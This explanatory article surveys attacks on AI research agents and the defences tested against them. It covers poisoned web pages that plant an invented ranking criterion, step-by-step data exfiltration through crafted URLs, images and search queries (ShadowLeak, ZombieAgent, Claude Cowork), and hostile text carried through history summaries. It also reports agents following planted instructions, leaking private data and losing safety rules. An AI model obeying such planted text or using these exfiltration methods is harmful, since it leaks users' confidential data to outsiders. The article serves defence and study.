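Supplier C could also change the standard of comparison without mentioning its own product at first. Luo and colleagues call this agenda seeding. In their version, the attacker publishes three pages on three new sites. One is a buying guide that agrees with mainstream reviews and doesn't mention the attacker's product, but adds a passage about a measure that reviewers supposedly overlook. The other two, a laboratory report and a technical explainer, are about that measure and put the attacker's product far ahead on it. None of the pages addresses an AI or claims the product is the best overall.

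In one run, on portable power stations, the agent's first queries returned the guide and the explainer, which described a "Transient Load Stability Index". In the second round, the agent searched for the index by name and found the laboratory report. It then ranked the attacker's product first, although that product led on none of the four ordinary criteria.

The experiment covered 20 product categories, each with five invented products that had preset scores on those four criteria. The right answer was the product that led on three criteria, and the attacker's product ranked third. The agent wrote three queries, took notes on the results and proposed follow-up queries. After three rounds of searching, it wrote a ranked report. Luo and colleagues compared agenda seeding with two other attacks that also used three pages. One used promotional pages that called the attacker's product the best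 overall, and the other used the same pages but added a sentence to each asking AI assistants to list the product first. The study consisted of 3,520 runs, and each figure below comes from 100 of them.

| Attack | Attacker's product ranked first, with 18 ordinary pages per category | Attacker's product ranked first, with 6 ordinary pages per category |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Promotional pages | 0% | 6% |
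| Promotional pages with an added instruction | 5% | 1% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% |

The agents read the promotional pages in every run and cited them in almost every report, but most of the other sources contradicted those pages. No ordinary page mentioned the invented measure, so none contradicted it. The measure appeared in at least 96% of the reports under agenda seeding.

Agenda seeding beat the injected instruction in the table, but that instruction was a single fixed sentence. It was not revised after each failure, the step that made PIMiner so effective, so the result does not show that agenda seeding beats the best available injection.

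With six ordinary pages per category, Qwen3.8-Flash chose the attacker's product in 47.5% of runs, Kimi-K3 in 30% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 7.5%. DeepSeek still included the invented measure in every report, so a model can mention such a measure without basing its ranking on it.

Luo and colleagues also cut the research from three rounds to one, using Qwen and DeepSeek and the fuller set of pages. The attacker's product then came first in five of 80 runs (6.2%) instead of ten (12.5%), but these counts are too small to establish an effect. The share of reports that mentioned the measure fell from 95% to 65%. Follow-up searches were not always needed to find a page about the measure, since the opening queries retrieved one in 40% of the attacked runs with 18 ordinary pages per category and in 82% of those with six.

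These rates don't carry over to real purchasing. Because the products were fictional, the models could not use what they had learned about real makers. One model had written all 360 ordinary pages, and the search engine used BM25, a simple method that ranks pages by the words they share with the query. Luo and colleagues also ran the models with reasoning off, which probably made the attack easier. They present the experiment as proof that the attack is possible and do not estimate how often it would succeed against a deployed product.

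### Four defences against the invented criterion

The defence tests used Qwen and DeepSeek on both sets of pages, with 160 runs for each figure.

| Defence | Attacker's product first, under agenda seeding | Right product first, under agenda seeding | Right product first, with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Injection detection | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Query anchoring | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
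| Verification prompt | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% |

Injection detection is the filter for commands described earlier. It changed nothing here and raised the number of tokens per run by about 69%.

Query anchoring discards follow-up queries whose meaning is too far from the original question. Pan and colleagues proposed it in FORGE, where it reduced the infection rate from 38.5% to 18.3% on a set of ten queries. Luo and colleagues set the threshold to keep 90% of normal follow-up queries, which removed only 39% of the queries that named the invented measure. The filter missed the rest because a question about an obscure property of batteries is still close in meaning to other questions about batteries. The agent searched for the measure in 54.4% of runs, down from 75.6%, but the attacker's product came first just as often.

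The verification prompt tells the agent to cross-check its sources and to be suspicious of measures that only a few sources or promotional ones report. It more than halved the attack's success but worsened results in clean runs more than any other defense. With no attack, the agent gave no top choice in 12.5% of runs, and DeepSeek's rate of right answers fell to 76.2%. Luo and colleagues conclude that the prompt works mainly by making the agent draw fewer conclusions. The totals support this, but a missing recommendation does less harm than a wrong one because the analyst can see that it is missing. By their figures, about 85% of the attacked runs that named a product named the right one, compared with at most 79% without the prompt.

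Luo and colleagues propose provenance tagging, in which the software records how many sites have mentioned each named concept. If a follow-up query depends on a concept that only one site has mentioned, the software labels the pages first found through that query. The agent must not let a criterion decide the outcome if only labelled pages support it. They reason that a search for a term will always find pages that use it, so those pages don't independently confirm that the term matters.

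Tagging did no harm in clean runs but helped only a little, because only 21.2% of attacked runs triggered it. The opening queries had often already retrieved two of the attacker's sites. When Luo and colleagues replaced the explainer with a second buying guide on another site, tagging reduced the attacker's success only from 18.8% to 17.5%, while the verification prompt reduced it to 6.9%. Tagging also needs a record of which site introduced each idea, and a summarisation node can lose that record.

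### Whether cross-checking protects

Evidence suggests that when a research agent reads many sources, the accurate ones outweigh a single false page. The evidence is much weaker that they outweigh several false pages that agree with one another.

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added one machine-written, unreliable page to genuine search results in 300 test cases. With GPT-4.1-mini, the page produced its intended harm in 90.5% of runs when the system searched once with the user's exact question, 77.8% when the model chose its own searches, and 57.4% in a deep research agent. Much of this improvement seems to come from searching more. When the model that chose its own searches had to make a fixed number of them, the rate fell from 49.9% with three searches to 43.7% with six and 36.7% with nine. Without that requirement, the model often stopped early, and raising its search limit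 made almost no difference.

Moving from the single search to the deep research agent reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 88.9% to 9.4%, but that of misinformation only from 96.7% to 77.2%. The latter figure may understate the risk, because the false page appeared only in the first search and every later search diluted it, while a determined supplier could publish more than one page.

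In March 2026, a televised consumer-protection investigation spread invented expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials across the web for a fitness tracker that didn't exist, and several chatbots then recommended it. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the case and introduces HAE-GEO, a benchmark for studying similar attacks. The benchmark mixes 770 false pages about invented brands into a collection of 72,039 real ones. The false pages come in three versions that make the same claims. The simplest version just asserts the claim, the second places it inside an ordinary-looking guide or review, and the most elaborate gives it apparent support from ratings, certificates, test reports and customer feedback.

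Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions with each version. Bi and colleagues counted an agent as fooled if it had seen a false page about an invented brand and then presented the brand favourably. Claude Opus 4.8 was fooled in 29.7% of such runs by the bare claim, 38.6% by the disguised one and 51.6% by the one with faked support. A prompt warning about poisoned pages reduced these rates to 17.2%, 19.6% and 33.3%, but the warning made little difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, the agents became less likely to recognise that the evidence was unreliable from each version to the next, though not every agent did worse each time.

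The study also shows that agents seldom check claims independently. Bi and colleagues counted a check only if the agent searched for the specific brand and then opened a new page from a source outside the attack. Without the warning, about 2% of exposed runs included a check. With the warning, about 17% did, and this share was the same for all three versions of the attack. The rate at which agents were fooled still rose from 28.6% for the bare claim to 38.6% for the one with faked support, so fewer checks can't explain the rise. Agents that had accepted a false brand and then checked it corrected themselves in nine of 11 cases for the bare claim, six of nine for the disguised one and two of three for the one with faked support. These numbers are too small to show whether checks became less effective, but they suggest that an independent check usually works.

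The two models that Bi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning were fooled 9 to 20 percentage points less often when they reasoned before answering. One of them was Kimi-K3, which Luo and colleagues had tested without reasoning, so the rate they reported for it would probably be lower with reasoning.

A careful agent's only clue that a brand is invented is that nobody outside the attack has mentioned it. But Supplier C is a real company, so a search for its name would find plenty of genuine pages. The agent would have to check the specific battery life figure, and there may be no independent test of it.

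### Choosing sources, pages and rounds

A company can limit the agent's web search to a list of approved sites, as ChatGPT's deep research allows. This works quite well for the battery comparison, because the analyst knows the three suppliers and can list the trade press and safety regulators she trusts. The list would keep out supplier C's new review sites and all three pages of an agenda-seeding attack. This approach works much less well for an open question, such as which suppliers exist. The company also has to consider who can post on each approved site, since a respected trade magazine may host a forum. The list doesn't filter the data sheets that suppliers email.

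Excluding risky sites is a weaker version of the same idea. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight user-written platforms in Co-STORM and repeated all 176 questions. The agent didn't search more to compensate, so the number of different pages it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The average quality score fell very little, from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale, although Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that blocking degrades the reports. They also warn that their scores mostly reflect how well the model writes and may miss the loss of first-hand experience. For the analyst, forum posts are unlikely to be the best evidence on price or delivery, so blocking them seems a precaution with little downside, but the agent can still retrieve pages from every other site that outsiders can edit or create.

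Planted text has less effect when an agent reads full pages instead of snippets. When Zhang and colleagues added about 130 words to the end of three complete Reddit threads per cluster, the reports named the invented product in 30% to 53% of runs where the search returned an altered thread. In the three-page attack on snippets, which used only 13 words, the rate was 42% to 62%. Each of the three agents named the product 9 to 12 percentage points less often with full pages, although the planted text was ten times as long. But a full page can also contain material that a snippet would cut off, such as hidden instructions.

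More rounds of searching help if the later searches find pages the attacker doesn't control, as they did in Dong and colleagues' tests, where the false page appeared once. In agenda seeding, the agent's later searches use the attacker's own term and can return more of the attacker's pages. Adding rounds is therefore a poor safeguard by itself, and each extra query also reveals more to the search provider about what the company is working on. The agent could base its extra searches on the analyst's original criteria instead of terms it picked up from earlier results, though neither study tested this.

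A separate step for judging sources can work better than a reminder in the agent's prompt. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini screen the search results before the agent saw them. It caught only 44.2% of the unreliable pages, but that cut successful attacks by about half, while the reminder had little effect. However, the system in that test searched only once, so an agent that heeded the reminder could not search again, whereas the agent given the verification prompt in the agenda-seeding experiment could.

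The analyst's request names price, delivery and safety as the criteria. Before letting any other criterion affect the ranking, the agent could ask her and tell her which site introduced it. None of the four defences that Luo and colleagues tested does this. The check would expose crude agenda seeding with little effort, but supplier C could still get past it by presenting its invented measure as a matter of safety.

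## Queries, links and reports as a way out

Text planted in an email or a web page can distort the report or make the agent send company data to an outsider. The agent can leak data even without permission to send mail or change files, because even a read-only tool sends a message each time the agent uses it.

If the agent requests a URL that contains supplier A's contract price, whoever runs the site receives the price, even if the page doesn't exist. Likewise, the search provider receives whatever the agent puts in a search query, and whoever runs a connector's server receives the queries sent to it.

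Users rarely see these messages. According to *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), current agent software asks users to approve each tool but does not inspect individual requests. A user who approves "web search" therefore approves every later query without seeing it. Interfaces also tend to shorten long addresses, which can hide data at the end.

Data can leave through three outlets:

| Outlet | What sends the data | Who receives it | In the battery comparison |
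|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the agent makes | The fetch tool, or code the agent runs | Whoever runs the site | The agent opens an address on B's site that contains A's price |
| Links and images in the report | The reader's browser, mail program or chat program | Whoever hosts the image or linked page | The analyst opens the report and her browser loads a picture from B's server |
| Queries | The search tool or a connector | The search provider or connector operator, and anyone who can read their logs | A query mentions A's price and delivery terms |

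### Images and links that load on display

The security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI in early 2023 that ChatGPT could leak data through images, as he recounts in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* on his blog, Embrace The Red. Microsoft had the same problem in Bing Chat and fixed it that May by generally preventing images from loading. OpenAI added a check on addresses in December 2023. The security firm Tenable (2025) found that the check always allowed Bing addresses, including those in Bing's search results that redirect to other sites. An attacker whose site was in Bing's index could therefore get past the check.

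The program that displays the report can also leak data. In May 2026, Willison described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an office agent that could email its own user without approval. The emails could contain images from outside servers, so opening one could send data to an attacker. That data could include links for downloading the user's OneDrive files without a login. PromptArmor, the security firm that found the flaw, reports in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the attack had a high success rate even against Claude Opus 4.7. It also warns that messaging apps such as Telegram may load a preview of a link before anyone clicks on it.

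A company can close most of this outlet by displaying reports without outside images or link previews. The analyst would lose little. Her report still needs links for its citations, but without previews they send nothing until she clicks, and the software could reject any link that doesn't match a page the agent retrieved.

### ShadowLeak

The attack in Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) needed neither an image nor a click. Radware, a security firm, tested ChatGPT's deep research with a connected Gmail account and web browsing. The data took this route:

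1. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email about a staff restructuring, with instructions to the agent in its formatted text. The attacker can hide them, for instance in white letters on a white background.
2. The user asks deep research to go through the day's mail for information about a new employee.
3. The agent reads a genuine message from the personnel department, which contains an employee's name and home address, and then the attacker's email.
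4. The model follows the instructions, encodes the name and home address, and adds the result to a web address on the attacker's server.
5. The browsing tool opens that address from OpenAI's servers, and the attacker receives the data.

Radware's first attempts failed because the model recognised a plain request to send personal data as malicious. Later versions got the agent to use its browsing tool, but some requests failed and others arrived without the data. The attack became reliable when Radware added an instruction to the email to encode the data in Base64 first, supposedly for security. Base64 is a standard encoding that anyone can reverse, but the tool then received only a string of characters with no recognisable name in it. Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but does not say how many it ran.

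Companies commonly monitor the traffic that leaves their network and devices. In ShadowLeak, the user's browser communicated only with ChatGPT, and the request to the attacker started in OpenAI's data centre, so it never crossed the company's network. Only OpenAI could have blocked it. Earlier leaks such as EchoLeak passed through the user's own software when it displayed an image. OpenAI already checked the addresses of displayed images, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open.

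Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Radware demonstrated the attack only through Gmail but expects it to work through any connector that brings in text, including shared files, calendar invitations and chat messages. Hostile text can be very short. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) got an agent on a local test system to leak data by placing instructions in the automatic preview of a web page, such as its title or snippet.

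### ZombieAgent and addresses the model didn't write

OpenAI next prohibited ChatGPT from modifying addresses, so the agent could open an address only exactly as it had found it. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this rule, which the company reported in September 2025. The attacker's email contained a ready-made address for each letter and digit, plus one for a space. The model opened them in the order that spelled out the private data, and the attacker read the data from the server's log. Radware also made separate addresses for each position in the text to keep the characters in order.

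Choosing one of *N* addresses conveys up to log₂ *N* bits, and *k* such choices in a known order convey up to *k* × log₂ *N*. With 37 addresses, that is about 5.2 bits per request. A four-digit price from Supplier A contains about 13.3 bits, so B could receive it in four requests with ten addresses or in two with a hundred. A contract page of 3,000 characters would take 3,000 requests at one character each. Banning composed addresses therefore protects long documents much better than short facts such as a price. The three exposed paths in the battery comparison that end in a composed address may remain after such a ban, but carry less information per request.

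Radware's ZombieAgent attack also used ChatGPT's memory. To guard against stored instructions, OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat after using connectors, and from opening an attacker's address stored in memory. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. In the attack, the user shared a hostile file with ChatGPT, which saved two rules from it. Under the first, ChatGPT had to read a particular email from the attacker before answering any message, and follow the instructions there. Under the second, it had to save any sensitive information the user shared. The attacker's addresses were in the email, so the ban on opening addresses from memory didn't apply. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025.

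### The check against an independent index

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) describes a stricter check. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that records public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before the agent opens an address automatically, the software looks for exactly that address in the crawler's index. An address that the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain one user's private data. If the address isn't in the index, either the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open it. The check also covers images.

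The check would stop ShadowLeak, because no crawler would have found an address containing that employee's encoded details. It would also stop ZombieAgent's ready-made addresses unless the crawler had already indexed them.

An attacker can still assign a meaning to each of several pages already in the index. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges this, and Rehberger points out that anyone with a fairly large website probably has enough indexed pages already. If supplier B has a hundred indexed product pages, two page visits could reveal A's four-digit price. B would still have to get its instructions past the model, and Rehberger considers the check a significant improvement that makes attacks more complex.

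He suggests that OpenAI could also store each page for a few minutes or prevent the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. Either step would interfere with a code that has one page for each digit from 0 to 9, since sending a price such as 88.08 means opening the page for 8 three times. But neither would stop a code that has separate pages for each position, as in ZombieAgent, because the agent never has to open the same page twice. Such a code needs 40 indexed pages to send four digits.

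The check has other limits. A user can dismiss the warning, and Rehberger believes ChatGPT treats any address the user types as safe for that chat. He also doubts that every team at OpenAI will apply the check, because the company's macOS and iOS apps at first lacked the earlier version. OpenAI says the check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy. The check also can't examine search queries in the same way, because the agent must be able to write new ones.

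### The same problem in Claude

Anthropic's fetch tool for Claude had a similar rule. It could open addresses that the user had typed, addresses that a search had returned, and links on pages it had already fetched. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul exploited the last permission by building a site with links for each letter, which Claude followed to spell out its user's name, home city and employer. The site showed its instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. *The Read-Only Lie*, by dyb, notes that the tool could make only GET requests, the kind a browser uses to read a page, and that these were enough to leak the data.

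Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by stopping the tool from following links on pages it has fetched. This makes research harder because, when a trade article links to the laboratory report behind its figures, the agent now has to search for that report. An index check would let the agent follow the link if a crawler had already found the report.

### Why an approved domain can still leak

A domain allow-list, or list of approved sites, identifies the company that runs a server, but that company may accept data for anyone who opens an account.

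PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated this in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that blocks connections to almost all domains. In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property files and uploaded a document containing hidden instructions. Claude then ran a command that used the attacker's access key to upload the largest available file to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own file storage service. Nobody had to approve the upload, and the virtual machine allowed the connection because Anthropic's domain was one of the few it permitted.

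PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for the main demonstration. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 leaked customer records in the same way, although it was generally more resistant to injection. The firm gives no success rates for either model.

Rehberger had found the flaw in the Claude chat product in October 2025. The default setting was supposed to allow access only to package managers, services that supply software components, but the list of allowed domains also included Anthropic's own API. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, he proposes that the virtual machine should connect only to the logged-in user's account. This would close the gap by checking the recipient's account as well as the domain. Anthropic first closed his report as out of scope, then said it should not have. After the Cowork demonstration, the company was changing the virtual machine to restrict file access,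 according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

Willison has collected similar failures in other products:

| Product | What the list allowed | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI | Images from Google's documents domain | A Google Form on that domain stored data contained in the image's address |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Images from a domain linked to Salesforce | The domain had expired, so the researchers registered it themselves |
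| Google Antigravity | A service for testing web requests | Anyone could create a page there and read the requests sent to it |

A link can also start on an approved site and redirect the agent elsewhere, which OpenAI gives as one reason for checking whole addresses. An allow-list that the analyst chose to keep out supplier C's review sites may therefore not prevent leaks. To rely on it for that, she would also need to know whether any approved site forwards visitors or stores what they send.

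### What one connector learns from another

ChatGPT allows a custom connector to offer only a search and a fetch function, so the agent cannot delete or change data through it. But the connector's operator still receives every query. Rehberger tested this in Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*. He connected deep research to Linear, a service for tracking software tasks, and to his own server, which recorded everything it received, then asked for a table of all open issues.

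ChatGPT sent Rehberger's server sensitive information from the Linear tickets. In one query, it combined a service's name and login credentials that had been in separate tickets. This shows that the product didn't keep one connector's data out of queries to another. Rehberger had planted instructions in the tickets and in his server's description of its tools to make a leak more likely, so the test doesn't measure how often this happens without an attacker. An old test instruction that he had left in a ticket for a different agent also made ChatGPT start looking for a way to post a message on Slack.

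Rehberger quotes OpenAI documentation stating that ChatGPT could use information from connectors in its web searches, and he found that those searches went to Bing and Shopify. If the analyst added a price-data service from a small vendor, that vendor could receive text from her mailbox or from A's contract. She can reduce this risk by choosing which connectors are active in a run, but the agent then can't use the sources she turns off.

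### What a list of queries reveals

Queries can leak data without any hostile text. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an observer could learn from a research agent's web searches alone. The observer, a language model, saw the searches for one task in order, but not the company's documents or the agent's answers. A search provider, or anyone with access to the provider's logs, would be in the same position.

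The benchmark has 1,001 tasks, and 790 of them mix documents from fictional companies with public web pages. Each task is a chain of questions in which one answer becomes part of the next question. For example, one answer is that online traffic at a shop called Lee's Market grew by 15% in 2020, and the next question asks about something on the public web that also involves 15%. An agent might search twice for Lee's traffic growth and then search for the second subject together with "15%". None of these searches reveals much by itself, but an observer who sees all three can work out the growth figure. Gurung and colleagues call this the mosaic effect.

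The researchers tested whether the observer could guess what the agent was researching, answer questions about the private documents, or state private facts without being asked about them. In the figures below, a run counts as leaking if the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in either of the last two tests. All three versions started from the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

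| Version of the model | Tasks solved completely | Runs that leaked | Web searches per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained only to solve tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained to solve tasks and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training the model only to solve tasks made it search almost twice as often, which seems to explain part of its better performance and also gave the observer more queries to analyze. Nothing in that training discouraged it from putting private details in a query. Telling the original model to protect private data reduced leaks only to 25.5% of runs, mainly because it searched the web less, and the wording of its searches changed little.

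For the privacy training, Gurung and colleagues built a classifier that estimates the probability *P* that a set of queries leaks something. Each time the agent wrote a batch of queries *w*, the training calculated two costs, where *W* contains the new batch and the queries for the current and previous questions:

direct cost = max(0, *P*(*w*) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, *P*(*W*) − max(*P*(*W* without *w*), 0.5))

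The model received the larger of two penalties, direct or mosaic. Suppose a batch of queries scores only 0.3 on its own but raises the score of the whole set from 0.4 to 0.8. Its direct penalty is 0 and its mosaic penalty is 0.3, so the model is penalized for what the queries reveal together, even though the new ones look harmless.

The trained model still searched more than the original, but the share of its queries that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%. It answered the questions about web documents almost as accurately as the model trained only to solve tasks (66.3% against 66.8%), so most of the leaks weren't necessary for better research. When Gurung and colleagues also removed every named entity from the queries before they were sent, leaks fell to 1.1% of runs, but the agent solved only 52.6% of tasks.

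A more capable observer finds more leaked information. On 100 of the tasks, replacing the usual observer and judge with Claude Opus 4.7 raised the privacy-trained model's measured leak rate from 7.3% to 14.3%, but the ranking of the three versions stayed the same.

In other respects the test probably overstates the everyday risk. Gurung and colleagues designed the chains of questions to encourage leaks, and real users are unlikely to ask anything so artificial. A search provider may also see the queries mixed with those of other users. The privacy training has so far worked on three models of up to seven billion parameters, all in the same simple agent, so its effect on a large commercial model is unknown.

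The analyst's agent could produce a similar pattern through queries that are each a reasonable step in the research. It might search for the notice period in A's standard contracts, then for current prices near the figure in the company's own contract, and then for B's delivery capacity. The search provider could infer from these queries that the company is thinking of leaving A and roughly what it pays now.

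### What each control closes and costs

Lockdown Mode is OpenAI's most restrictive option. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for enterprise plans on 13 February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and smaller businesses on 4 June. The agent can browse only stored copies of pages, so browsing sends no live requests out of OpenAI's network. The setting also disables deep research, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* concludes that ChatGPT loses most of what makes its research features useful.

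Even this mode leaves some routes open. In managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable connected apps, so administrators have to decide which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them not to enable an app's write actions unless they can confirm that an attacker wouldn't see the effects.

| Control | Outlet | What can still leak | Cost to the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside images or link previews | Display | Data in links that the reader clicks | Charts and photographs from the web |
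| No composed addresses | Agent's requests | Short facts, through the choice of address | Pages whose addresses the agent would have to construct |
| Index check | Agent's requests and displayed images | Short facts, through the choice of indexed page | New or unlisted pages need the user's approval |
| No following of links on fetched pages | Agent's requests | Short facts, through the choice of search result | A separate search for each linked source |
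| Domain allow-list | Agent's requests | Anything an approved site stores or forwards | All other sites |
| Privacy training | Queries | Private facts in 6.5% of test runs | 1.2 percentage points of task success |
| Privacy training and removal of names | Queries | Private facts in 1.1% of test runs | 6.7 percentage points of task success |
| Lockdown Mode | Live web requests and images | Data sent through enabled apps | Deep research itself |

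The drawbacks of privacy training are measured against the model trained only to solve tasks. Both versions solved more tasks and leaked less than the original model.

For the battery comparison, blocking outside images and checking addresses against an index would hardly limit the research, because most useful pages about the three suppliers should already be public. Links that suppliers send by email may need the analyst's approval. Neither measure protects the queries, and the company can't add privacy training to a commercial model by changing a setting. But it could run the public and private research in separate stages, so that the model writing the web searches has no access to A's contract. The analyst could do a simple version of this herself by disconnecting the drive and mailbox during the web research and then comparing the published prices with the contract.

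## Summarisation nodes: filter or relay

If the company runs the web research and the contract review in separate stages, most agents use a summary to carry the web findings to the stage that can read supplier A's contract. The summary works as a filter if it leaves out hostile text, and as a relay if it repeats that text to a model that never opened the original page.

### Four kinds of summary

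| Summary | What it replaces | Who reads it next | Whether the reader can return to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on one source | A page, email or file | The model doing the research | Yes, by opening the source again |
| A subagent's findings | Everything the subagent read | The orchestrator | Only if the subagent saved it |
| Compression of a long history | The agent's earlier steps | The same agent, as it continues | Only if the system saved it |
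| Final synthesis | All the findings | The analyst | Yes, through the citations |

A sentence from one web page can pass through all four. Anthropic calls its subagents "intelligent filters", but they filter for relevance to the task, so hostile text can get through if it is relevant.

Compression, which developers usually call compaction, removes the most. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) gives an exact rule for it in a simple research agent. At step *k*, the model receives the user's question and the history *hₖ*, then produces some reasoning *tₖ* and an action *aₖ*. A search also returns documents, *oₖ*. The next history is:

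after a search: *hₖ₊₁* = *hₖ* + *tₖ* + *aₖ* + *oₖ*

after a plan or a draft: *hₖ₊₁* = *hₖ* + *tₖ* + *aₖ*

after a summary: *hₖ₊₁* = *aₖ*

A search adds its results to the history, while a summary replaces the whole history. If the analyst's agent reads twenty pages and then summarises them, from the next step on it has only her question and the summary. If the summary gives a battery life of 5,000 charges for supplier C, the agent has no record that the figure came from one review site or that two other pages contradicted it. It could search again but has no particular reason to.

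Other agents keep a little more. The one in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task and the most recent step word for word, and deletes everything earlier, including the previous summary. A hostile page read in that last step would therefore stay in the context in full, even if the summary left it out.

A system can also save the full history to a file. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested this with four models on three sets of long tasks and found no consistent improvement over ordinary summaries. Builders therefore have little reason to keep the full history for performance, although an investigator would need it to trace a false claim.

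### Whether summaries protect

Summarising can filter out planted instructions because it drops irrelevant text. A summary of B's prices need not include an instruction about another supplier's contract. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, planted instructions in AgentDojo's simulated tasks and had models compress the histories. Each instruction contained an identifier that the attacker needed, such as an account number or web address. Of 1,472 summaries, produced with various prompts and models, 918 (62%) omitted the identifier.

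The summarisation prompt strongly affects whether an attacker's identifier reaches the summary. With instructions to include exact recipients, account numbers and amounts, 80% of the summaries of banking tasks kept the identifier. A prompt designed to suppress identifiers reduced this to zero. But the analyst needs exact names, prices and dates, so her agent can't use a prompt that suppresses them.

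The summariser is also a model that reads hostile text, so an attacker can influence what it treats as important. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested models that review security logs. One attack succeeded on 96% of summaries against simple defences, usually by getting the model to omit the intrusion recorded in the log or play it down. The summaries almost never called the log harmless outright, so a check for that verdict would have missed nearly all the successful attacks.

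A summary can also omit text that protects the company. In *Governance Decay* (2026), attackers got summarisers to drop safety rules from the history, and the agents then broke them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never broke the rules under the fixed versions of the attack, but a search for more effective wording raised its violation rate to 65%. Gemini 3.5 Flash broke the rules in 19% of runs when the attacker only supplied enough text to crowd them out of the summary. In the same way, the analyst's agent could lose a rule against putting contract prices in web searches.

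Later steps tend to rely on a summary because the system itself wrote it. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces prompts from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that tell the next model to build on the work in the summary. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 compression prompts and finds that most ask for decisions and next steps. The summariser may invent a plan in response, and the agent can't distinguish that plan from an established fact, which can misdirect its actions. The paper proposes deleting summary entries that the history doesn't support, but this probably wouldn't remove a claim planted by a hostile page, because the page is part of the history.

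### Planted instructions and planted data

Few experiments have yet followed hostile text through compression. The two most detailed come from late 2026, and neither tested a research agent. The agenda-seeding experiment by Luo and colleagues provides some related evidence, since the invented measure nearly always survived the agents' note-taking.

Fei and colleagues found that recent models usually recognise planted instructions but seldom recognise planted data. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 kept the attacker's identifier in 220 summaries and labelled it with words such as "malicious" or "untrusted" in 219 of them. In live sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 19 of 20 summaries kept the attacker's account number but recorded it as part of an instruction that the agent had declined.

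In the test with plain data, the user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice, which came from the attacker, stated a different account number but contained no instructions. After the system compressed the history, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Progent, a program that derives an agent's permissions from the user's request, then decided which payments to allow. Working from the summary, it allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%), or 59% when a stronger model wrote the permissions. It never allowed that payment when it worked from the user's own messages. In a further test, an agent using the summary and the permissions derived from it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

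A free-text warning about suspicious text reduces the risk, but a later model can still ignore it. When a summary kept an attacker's identifier, Progent's permissions named it in 7 of 230 cases if the summary contained a warning word and in 349 of 536 if it did not. The two groups also differed in other ways, so Fei and colleagues added one warning sentence to 150 unflagged summaries and changed nothing else. The share of permissions naming the attacker fell from 61% to 39%.

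### Text that appears to come from the user

Compression can also change who seems to have said something. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested the summary prompts and conversation-handling code of nine open-source coding agents. Five of them turn the conversation into a single string before summarising it, with a text label naming the speaker before each turn. An attacker can write the user's label into a web page, and the summariser can't distinguish the forged line from one the user typed. The other four agents record the speaker in a separate field, which text on a page can't alter.

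In 15 runs per agent, the summary presented a forged approval as the user's own 87% to 100% of the time with the five agents that use text labels, and never with the other four. The planted text often survived in the second group too, but the summaries attributed it to a document. Correct attribution helps against a forged approval, but a false price can do harm even if the summary correctly attributes it to B.

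Dabirsiaghi ran 54 chains of five successive summaries, and planted text that was in the first summary was always in the fifth. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes how a system that saves a summary for later runs can carry such text further. Longer histories didn't stop one agent's summary from crediting the forged approval to the user. It did so in all three runs at each of seven lengths, up to about 908,000 tokens.

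A forged request can also steer an agent away from evidence. Dabirsiaghi planted a request to leave certain files alone, and the agents' later plans avoided them in 92% of runs. They did so in 98% of runs when the user had really made the request and 6% when nobody had. A supplier might keep a research agent away from a competitor's safety certificates this way.

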